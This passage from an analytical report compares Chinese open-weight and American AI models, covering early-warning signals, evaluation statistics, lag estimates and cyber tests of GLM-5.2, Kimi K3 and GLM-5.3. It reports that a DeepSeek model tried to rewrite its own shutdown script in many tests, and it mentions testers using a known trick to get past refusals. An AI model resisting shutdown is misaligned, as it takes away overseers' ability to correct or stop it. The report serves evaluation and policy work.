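This is close to the comparison an agency would want to make itself. A model that beats every existing open model in a dangerous area increases other countries' capabilities, even if its average score is ordinary. DeepSeek will also state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it published the model. But the ratings rest on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits, and the company has not promised to publish its full analyses for the top tier.

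A hosted model can also behave better than the same model run from downloaded weights. The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12 percent with them. People who download the weights don't get the filters, so a test of the hosted service can understate what those people will be able to do with the model.

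Developers usually publish their own test scores on launch day, and they tend to select tests on which the model does well. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier on the company's published results, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, where V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

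Missing results are a bigger problem for a security agency than flattering ones. Z.ai published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, although CAISI judged it probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3. Twenty-four tested vision or the ability to act as an agent, and none covered cyberattacks, biology or chemistry. Missing results don't show that a model lacks dangerous skills, so self-reported scores are most useful for ruling out a model on general ability. Few companies understate their own product, so a model that trails the best open one on its maker's chosen tests probably trails it overall.

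Uploads to Hugging Face come last. They show whether the weights are public and how large the model is, but give no advance warning. Download counts and derivatives (models others have made by adapting the weights) take weeks longer to build up. They also measure popularity more than capability, and nobody counts the copies people run on their own machines.

Kaplan's objection to using loss as a limit also applies to publishing a formula based on these signals. A developer can make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't choose a model by its loss. To make the finished model look weaker, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. An agency should give more weight to signals that are expensive to fake, particularly once developers know they are being watched.

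### DeepSeek R1 in hindsight

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, and DeepSeek had left plenty of evidence in public by then.

| Signal | What was visible before R1 |
|---|---|
| Computing power | The base model, V3, used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Funding | A private hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for the company, which published no accounts |
| Technical papers | A February 2024 paper on mathematics described the reinforcement-learning method that R1 later used |
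| State policy | Beijing favoured open source in general but gave DeepSeek little or no direct support |
| Hosted version | DeepSeek put a preview, R1-Lite, on its website on 20 November 2024 and promised open weights |
| Developer's claims | DeepSeek reported that the preview matched OpenAI's o1-preview on two mathematics tests |
| Uploads | DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024 and V3 on 26 December |

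The compute figure uses a standard approximation of six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek's technical report put the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. The resulting estimate is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states', so V3 would have fallen below both. The reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 added comparatively little compute.

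Funding and state policy would have been no more help. Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder to a government symposium only after V3 had attracted attention, so Beijing also seems to have been reacting to the company's success. The useful signs were technical. By the end of December, an analyst could have known that DeepSeek had released a strong, cheap base model, put a working reasoning model on its website and said it planned to release the weights. R1 was the obvious next step, and it arrived 25 days after V3.

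Most observers outside the field did not consider V3 and R1-Lite together. Separately, V3 was a good conventional model and R1-Lite was a demonstration that outsiders could not download. These observers also had little reason to expect R1 to come with the MIT licence, which permits almost anything, because V3's licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. Nobody could have predicted the fall in Nvidia's share price from the papers, because it depended on investors' beliefs as much as on the model.

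Better early warning would have done little to speed up the US government's response to R1 without testers who were ready to start. R1's importance was widely recognized by late January 2025, but CAISI didn't publish its evaluation of DeepSeek's models until 30 September, more than eight months later. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

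Hindsight also makes the right clues easy to pick out. More than a dozen Chinese organisations release capable open models, and most publish papers, previews and impressive scores. An analyst in December 2024 would have had to single out DeepSeek without also raising the alarm about all the others.

### How many evaluations to pay for

An invented example shows how hard it is to spot an important release early. Suppose developers publish 120 notable open-weight models a year, and 3 of them are important. An agency combines its signals into a screen that correctly classifies 90 percent of the important models and 90 percent of the others.

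| | Matter | Don't matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for full testing | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.3 | 105.3 | 105.6 |
| Total | 3 | 117 | 120 |

The screen flags about 14 models a year, of which about 3 are important. Four out of five alarms are false even though the screen is 90 percent accurate, because it wrongly flags a tenth of the unimportant releases, and that tenth outnumbers all the important ones. Officials who see 11 or 12 harmless models tested each year may conclude that the screen is broken when it is working as designed.

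The agency therefore has to budget for about 14 full evaluations, not 3. CAISI has published assessments of at least four Chinese releases in 2026, so 14 would be up to three and a half times as many. If each takes 22 days, as GLM-5.2 did, a single team working on one model at a time would be busy for 317 days of the year. It would also repeatedly fall behind, because if flagged releases arrive at random, there is a 58 percent chance that another appears before the team finishes the current one. Real releases cluster more than random ones would, as they did in the autumn of 2026, so the agency seems to need at least two teams.

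A flagged model has a 19 percent chance of being important, so testing flagged models is worthwhile, despite the false alarms, if missing an important release does more harm than about five unnecessary evaluations. For an unflagged model the chance is about 1 in 350, so testing every model would make sense only if a miss did more harm than about 350 unnecessary evaluations.

A model that can build working cyberattacks almost certainly meets the first condition. A wasted evaluation uses a few weeks of staff time and rented machines, whereas a miss leaves hospitals and power companies without a warning while attackers already have the model. A miss might not last all year, since download counts and user reports will eventually expose it, but a warning is most useful in the early weeks.

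That is a reason to flag more models, up to a point. Suppose the agency loosens its criteria so that it catches 99 percent of important models but wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest. It would then run about 26 evaluations a year, 12 more than before, and would find one additional important model roughly every four years, or one for about every 44 extra evaluations. Two teams could do this work, since 26 evaluations of 22 days each would fill about 80 percent of their year, but they would have little spare time when several releases came close together. An agency worried about mass-casualty weapons might accept the extra work.

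A short test between the screen and the full evaluation would cut the workload. If it were also right 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated to the screen's, only 3 or 4 models a year would need full testing. But the agency would miss 0.57 important models a year instead of 0.3. Short tests also tend to make models look less capable than they are. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the usual caps on how much computing an AI agent may use during a test can lead testers to underestimate its ability, including on cyber tasks. The short test should therefore cover the dangerous skills that developers leave out of their own results and give the model ample computing. The agency should drop a model only if it falls well below the best open-weight model available.

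## Measuring a gap in months

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The tests record only which tasks each model solved. To turn that record into a lag, CAISI estimates an ability score for every model, draws a trend line through the scores of each country's best models, and measures how far apart in time the two lines are. Each step involves choices, some of which can change the result by months.

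### From solved tasks to an ability score

The share of tasks a model solved works poorly for comparing models across several years, because nobody runs every model on every test. A model from 2024 may have been run only on tests that every current model passes. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, gets around this problem. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

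CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures. For the May evaluation, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks). V4 Pro took only nine of the benchmarks, but it can be compared with the other models because their tests overlap. If V4 Pro solves tasks that most older models failed, its estimated ability rises, even if it never took the older models' other tests.

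CAISI reports ability in points, on the kind of scale that chess players use for ratings. The scale is based on odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75 percent chance means odds of 3. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds on any task by ten. When two models attempt the same task its difficulty cancels out, which leaves

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

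V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it about three times V4 Pro's odds.

| If V4 Pro solves a task this often | Opus 4.6 solves it | GPT-5.5 solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI gives the V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scores a 95 percent margin of error of 28 points each. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a margin of about 40 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

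Hardly any single benchmark in CAISI's results shows a ratio that large. On PortBench, the private programming test, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and V4 Pro 44, an odds ratio of only 4.5. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models solve 50 of 100 tasks, both fail another 20, and V4 Pro solves half of the remaining 30. With an odds ratio of 14 on those 30, GPT-5.5 would solve about 28 of them. Overall, GPT-5.5 would score 78 percent and V4 Pro 65, an odds ratio of about 2.

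The model also makes the strong assumption that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. Epoch AI's index relaxes this assumption by estimating both a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. CAISI says it chose the version without slopes because it is simple and predicts results well.

A more general worry is that CAISI had only 35 test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test takers and far more questions than the exams for which statisticians developed the standard tools. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, they also warn that estimates of task properties are poor with 30 test takers, and they recommend checking the fitted statistical model by simulation. CAISI's May and July reports don't describe a simulation check,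 though errors in the difficulty of single tasks probably matter less for an AI model's overall score, which draws on hundreds of tasks.

### From scores to months

The appendix to CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 contains the fullest account of the trend lines. CAISI counts a model as frontier if its ability exceeds that of every earlier model from the same country. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models by least squares, starting with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines at the height of the Chinese model's score. For a straight line this comes to

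lag = (height of the American line now − Chinese score) / (points the American line gains per month).

Comparing V4 Pro with a single model gives roughly the same estimate. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier, in August 2025. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, the American frontier gained 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 a month.

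The gain was uneven, however. The frontier rose by about 33 points a month until early February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 999, and by about 100 a month over the next eleven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, one day before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had come out two days earlier, the best American score in CAISI's results table would have been 999, and the gap would have been 199 points instead of 460. The lag, counted back to GPT-5, would still have been eight months. So either measure can change a lot while the other barely changes.

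Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage, which is worse than either. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Most ability scales have no natural zero, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. V4 Pro's 800 points are 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the odds and lags would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 20 percent. *General capability*, an essay on such scales, points out that a pupil who gets six out of ten questions right on a school test is not 50 percent better at mathematics than one who gets four.

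Percentages of tasks solved do have a real zero, but they depend on which tasks are in the test. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, put the gap between the two countries at 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the method.

### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

Two weeks after the evaluation, Brand and Lambert (2026) objected in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that three of the nine tests accounted for the huge difference in scores. CAISI published the results for each test, so anyone can check this.

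| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (programming) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Average of these three | 76% | 56% | 41% |
| Average of the other six | 92% | 87% | 88% |

They are right about the arithmetic. On the other six tests, V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was less than three months old. The three disputed tests also count for more than a third of the result, because CAISI weighted five domains equally and the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test V4 Pro took in their domain. If the weights are applied only to the nine tests V4 Pro took, the disputed three make up half the total.

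The other six don't necessarily give the truer picture. Three are mathematics competitions on which all three models scored between 92 and 100 percent, too high to show much of a gap. Scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, are nearly as close to the ceiling. The critics' best evidence comes from the remaining two, SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierScience, which are both public. The models had room to differ on these tests, and V4 Pro scored only five to seven points below GPT-5.5.

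CAISI favours private tests because a model may have learned the answers to public ones in training. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks until its score goes up. CAISI describes PortBench and its version of ARC-AGI-2 as held out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on them. It also says that it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This answers the charge of cherry-picking for anyone who trusts CAISI, but outsiders still can't inspect PortBench.

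The other two disputed tests also have weaknesses. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only part of the cyber test and filled in the rest with its IRT model, so some of the evidence about V4 Pro's ability was itself an estimate based on that ability. ARC-AGI-2 is only "semi-private", because testers must send the questions to the companies that run the models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis published on the forum LessWrong, notes that closed models receive the questions through their own developers' services, while open ones receive them through other hosts. Any leak would therefore favour the closed models.

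The same analysis supports CAISI on the main point. It covers 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private, and measures the time between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By this method, open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, roughly in line with CAISI's eight months. The results hardly change when the open models are limited to Chinese ones.

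Some of the difference between public and private tests could come from poor hosting. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores without anyone noticing. That explanation doesn't fit CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on chips it rented itself and matched the GPQA score DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), says that V4 Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and puts it about three to six months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, the model came close to Opus 4.5, which was then five months old. CAISI derived a gap of two months from DeepSeek's published scores, but that is smaller than DeepSeek's own estimate, so the disagreement is between three to six months and eight. SPAR compared 194 self-reported results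 with independent ones and found the developers' scores five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

Analysts can measure the gap's size more easily than they can tell whether it is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda and contrasted the chart with Artificial Analysis's index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. Brand and Lambert cite Epoch AI's index, on which open models have lagged closed ones by three to seven months since R1, with no clear trend. However, the LessWrong analysis, which has no connection with the US government, finds that the lag was smallest around R1 and has grown since. To show a widening gap, an analyst has to compare the slopes of two lines, and each slope depends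 on the few models that set a national record, so one strong release can change the slope of the Chinese line.

The indexes also measure different things. scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. A gap can stay steady in everyday usefulness while widening on unfamiliar problems.

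Brand thinks the gap between open and closed models is smaller than CAISI's result implies. Lambert thinks the gap is larger than Brand does, though both consider the benchmarks imperfect. For a security agency, the private tests probably deserve more weight, because attackers usually target systems that the model has never seen. But the eight-month estimate comes from one set of tests, and half of it may depend on three of them.

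### Matching models instead of drawing lines

UK AISI used a simpler method in its July 2026 study of cyber skills. It ran open and closed models on the same tasks, matched each open model with a leading closed model that did about as well, and counted the months between the two release dates.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. UK AISI grades them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

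The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this network was therefore more than seven months, which is outside the headline range of four to seven months.

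UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its method the gap in cyber skills has narrowed. The earlier figure comes from internal tests that the institute has published only in summary, and the newer figure is based on two models.

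At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so $85 would pay for 71 runs with V4 Pro. Extra runs help if the model occasionally succeeds at a step, but not if the step is beyond it. An equal limit on tokens can therefore make a cheap model look further behind than it is for someone with a fixed budget. The size of the saving depends on the comparison. On tasks that both models solved reliably, V4 Pro cost UK AISI $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro anywhere from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

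Matching is easy to follow and doesn't assume that progress is linear. Its weakness is that few models score exactly the same, so the tester has to decide what counts as a match. This choice changed the lag that Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They recalculated the index many times from resampled data and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule, and six months when they required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

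The lenient rule counts a model as having caught up when it is probably still behind. A rough check supports the stricter rule. Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 points, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

Matching and trend lines can also give different lags for the same scores. In July, scaling01 applied both methods to Kimi K3. On the Artificial Analysis index, matching it to the nearest American models above and below gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, while the trend lines gave 2.9 months. On Epoch AI's index, matching gave 4.4 to 5.3 months and the trend lines gave 6.1. The estimates for this one model ranged from about one month to six, and the choice of index affected them more than the choice of method did.

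By the summer of 2026 readers could find all of the following figures for V4 Pro or for open models of its generation.

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's published scores | V4 Pro and American models | about 2 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3–6 |
| CAISI, own tests | V4 Pro and American models | about 8 |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | V4 Pro and closed models | 5 |
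| UK AISI, simulated network | V4 Pro and closed models | more than 7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open and best closed models | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 |

### What else moves the figure

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the tester's effort to get good work out of it. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. When a model acts as an agent, the software around it can matter even more. *Model or Scaffold?* cites earlier work in which changing the software shifted one model's score on a coding test by up to 30 percentage points.

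CAISI runs every model in the same basic agent software. Brand and Lambert argue that this understates what all the models can do, because developers train them to work in particular programs, such as Claude Code. They cite Bun, a large piece of software whose developers used AI models to move it from one programming language to another, with a million lines of changes, at a time when benchmarks suggested that models couldn't do such work. Better agent software would improve both sides' results, so it is unclear whether it would shorten or lengthen the lag. UK AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up to the open models and thinks that it slightly underestimated them.

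Token limits are another part of elicitation. CAISI allows one million weighted tokens for each PortBench or cyber task. It counts output in full, new input at 23 percent, and all input, including repeats, at 2 percent. For example, an agent might write 300,000 tokens and read one million tokens of new material, but take in 20 million in total because it rereads its notes at every step. It would then have used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens, nearly the whole allowance. A cap like this favours models that work concisely, and scaling01 considers the American models more concise than Kimi K3. UK AISI checked for this problem by raising its limit to 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

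Safeguards affect the comparison too. In its July assessment, CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, although the public versions have them. This is the right choice for measuring what each country's developers can build, but it overstates the closed models' lead in what a criminal can use today, because the criminal would first have to get past the filters. CAISI did not remove the refusals that developers had trained into the models, whether open or closed. Users can remove these from an open model, so an open model that refused some tasks would score below its real ability.

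Most estimates leave out unreleased models. Edwards and Emberson warn that their estimate of the lag is probably too short whenever closed labs hold back stronger models. But an unreleased model changes a backward-looking lag only if it reached the follower's current level before any released model did. Claude Mythos Preview was far ahead of Kimi K3 but newer than the American models that Kimi K3 matched, so including it did not change scaling01's matched lag.

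It matters much more for the forward-looking question of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced the model and about twice the backward-looking lag. Defenders need the forward-looking figure to know how long they have before a new capability spreads, but it is a forecast, whereas UK AISI's four to seven months describes how long open models took to match closed models' existing capabilities.

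The last source of error is the choice of dates. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI's data include both dates. Counting from the announcement adds about four months to the measured lag of an open model that matches o3. Companies also differ in how long they test a finished model before selling it, and release dates don't show this. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, and scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in American labs could add about a month to the true lag.

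### How to state a lag

Most of these problems are manageable if the person giving the figure also states what it compares. Two articles on the technology news site Tom's Hardware show how readers can otherwise be misled. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* took its figure from a Mozilla report. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months. A reader who saw both headlines could easily conclude that China had lost five months in a single autumn, but the first figure described open-weight models at the time, while the second was a warning about how far behind Chinese models might fall.

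A usable statement about V4 Pro would be longer than a headline but still short:

On CAISI's nine tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) did about as well as GPT-5, the best American model of August 2025. It matched a model less than three months old on six of the tests, but was much further behind on two private tests and one cyber test. The comparison covers only publicly released models.

This names the two groups, the tests and the dates, and it warns the reader that the results behind the average are split. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single distance for much the same reason, since one number doesn't show which capabilities the models have. An agency concerned with cyberattacks should publish a separate lag for cyber skills, as CAISI did in July.

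The statement should also include a range that reflects the choice of method. CAISI's margin of 28 points equals only about half a month of progress at the American frontier's average speed, and readers could mistake that for the total uncertainty. Public and private tests disagree by about four months. The range should be even wider for a model tested on very few tasks, as UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged for Kimi K3, whose overall cyber score was based on a single benchmark.

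Analysts should compare two lags only if they come from the same tests. CAISI put V4 Pro eight months behind in May and GLM-5.2 six months behind in July, but it changed the tests in between. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, from its published results and added a new cyber benchmark for which V4 Pro has no score. PortBench, which was used to test both models, suggests less progress than the two-month difference does. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and V4 Pro 44, a difference well within the margin of error.

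## Three Chinese releases in the summer of 2026

Between June and August 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot AI published three open-weight models, each probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out. Official testers examined all three, and their results help show whether each release changed what anyone could do, who gained from it and in which field.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged that overall it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but the model's results were very uneven. The table shows the percentages CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro (the previous best open-weight model) and Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview.

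| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics competitions (average) | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 39.3 | about 32 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 21.4 | not tested | 57.2 |

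GLM-5.2 nearly equalled Mythos Preview on the mathematics competitions, where all strong models now score near the top. It did about half as well on PortBench and even worse on ExploitBench. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and its score depends on how much control the attack gains.

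GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on every test outside cyber, so people who already ran V4 Pro gained almost nothing there. On the older cyber test, GLM-5.2 was about seven points ahead, although V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate. In UK AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 also matched a closed model one version newer than the one V4 Pro matched. The release therefore raised open-weight capability modestly, and only in cyber.

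Early coverage made much stronger claims. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2's ability to work as an agent rivalled that of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at roughly half the running cost. Z.ai placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, however, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that the model had matched Mythos at finding bugs. That may have been true on a narrow test, but finding a flaw is only part of an attack. On ExploitBench, where the model is given the flaw at the start, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind.

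Reports about the model's refusals also differ, probably because the testers worded their requests differently. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when the testers added a publicly known trick for getting past refusals. Those 30 requests stated a harmful purpose. The model never refused when CAISI gave it ten attack-building tasks that didn't state one, and a criminal could leave the purpose out too.

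In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't measure the model's ability in biology.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that an attacker gains more from a weaker model on private machines than from a stronger one that its developer controls. Saxe says no single task holds most criminal groups back, but a private agent that helps with many tasks could change how they work. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) partly counters this, noting that researchers can already find many of the same bugs as models like Mythos without using them. Saxe's point about access still holds. GLM-5.2 did little to close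 the gap between American and Chinese developers, but it made useful cyber skills cheaper and more private for everyone else.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Soon afterwards, Xinhua reported that the model ranked third in the world on a general index, which made it look as if the American lead had almost vanished.

The joint test of Kimi K3's cyber skills that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July had different results. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But in all 41 tasks it never reached full code execution, the most serious result, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached it on 20 tasks on average. On UK AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models.

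A score of zero on only 41 tasks rules out a high success rate but not a low one. A model that succeeded on 7 percent of such tasks would still score zero about one time in twenty.

The average for the network has the opposite weakness, because it can obscure a rare success. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10 percent and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. An attacker with time and computing power could make that many attempts against a target that doesn't react. The test didn't penalize setting off alarms, but on a well-run network the early failures might expose the attacker. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it initial access.

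No open-weight model appears to have completed this network before. Small organisations in any country with poor defences were most at risk from the release. The results don't show that China had caught up with the United States in cyber skills.

The general ranking was a better guide to business. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, judges that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion. By contrast, it says, nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work. Kimi K3 therefore probably shifted the commercial balance more than the military or criminal one, and an agency that treated "third in the world" as a security finding would have been misled.

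### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after it released GLM-5.2. In June, a sceptic had told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai had greatly expanded the post-training. This approach partly avoided the limits the sceptic described. Z.ai also said that software improvements had more than doubled the speed of its reinforcement learning (SemiAnalysis, 2026).

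It is less clear whether Z.ai intended the cyber skill or got it as a side effect. Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Z.ai's launch text calls the cyber capabilities "emergent", as quoted in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Both accounts could be partly true. If deliberate practice produced most of the gain, other developers can leave out that practice, much as Moonshot later removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. If the skill comes with better coding, every strong coding model will have some of it.

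Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks, until about 28 August, while it tested the model's controls and let selected security partners use it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes these measures as temporary guardrails, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register for their strongest cyber models. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai defended the release by arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed-model companies. That is a reasonable complaint, since Anthropic had decided which defenders could use Mythos Preview.

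Z.ai also said it had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, though those systems protect only its own service.

Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 show the same difference between finding and exploiting flaws as GLM-5.2's results. Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5. At exploiting them, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 78.0 percent for Mythos 5.

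### What outside testers found

Z.ai and Anthropic are rivals, but both benefit if people think GLM-5.3 is formidable, so results from other testers are especially useful.

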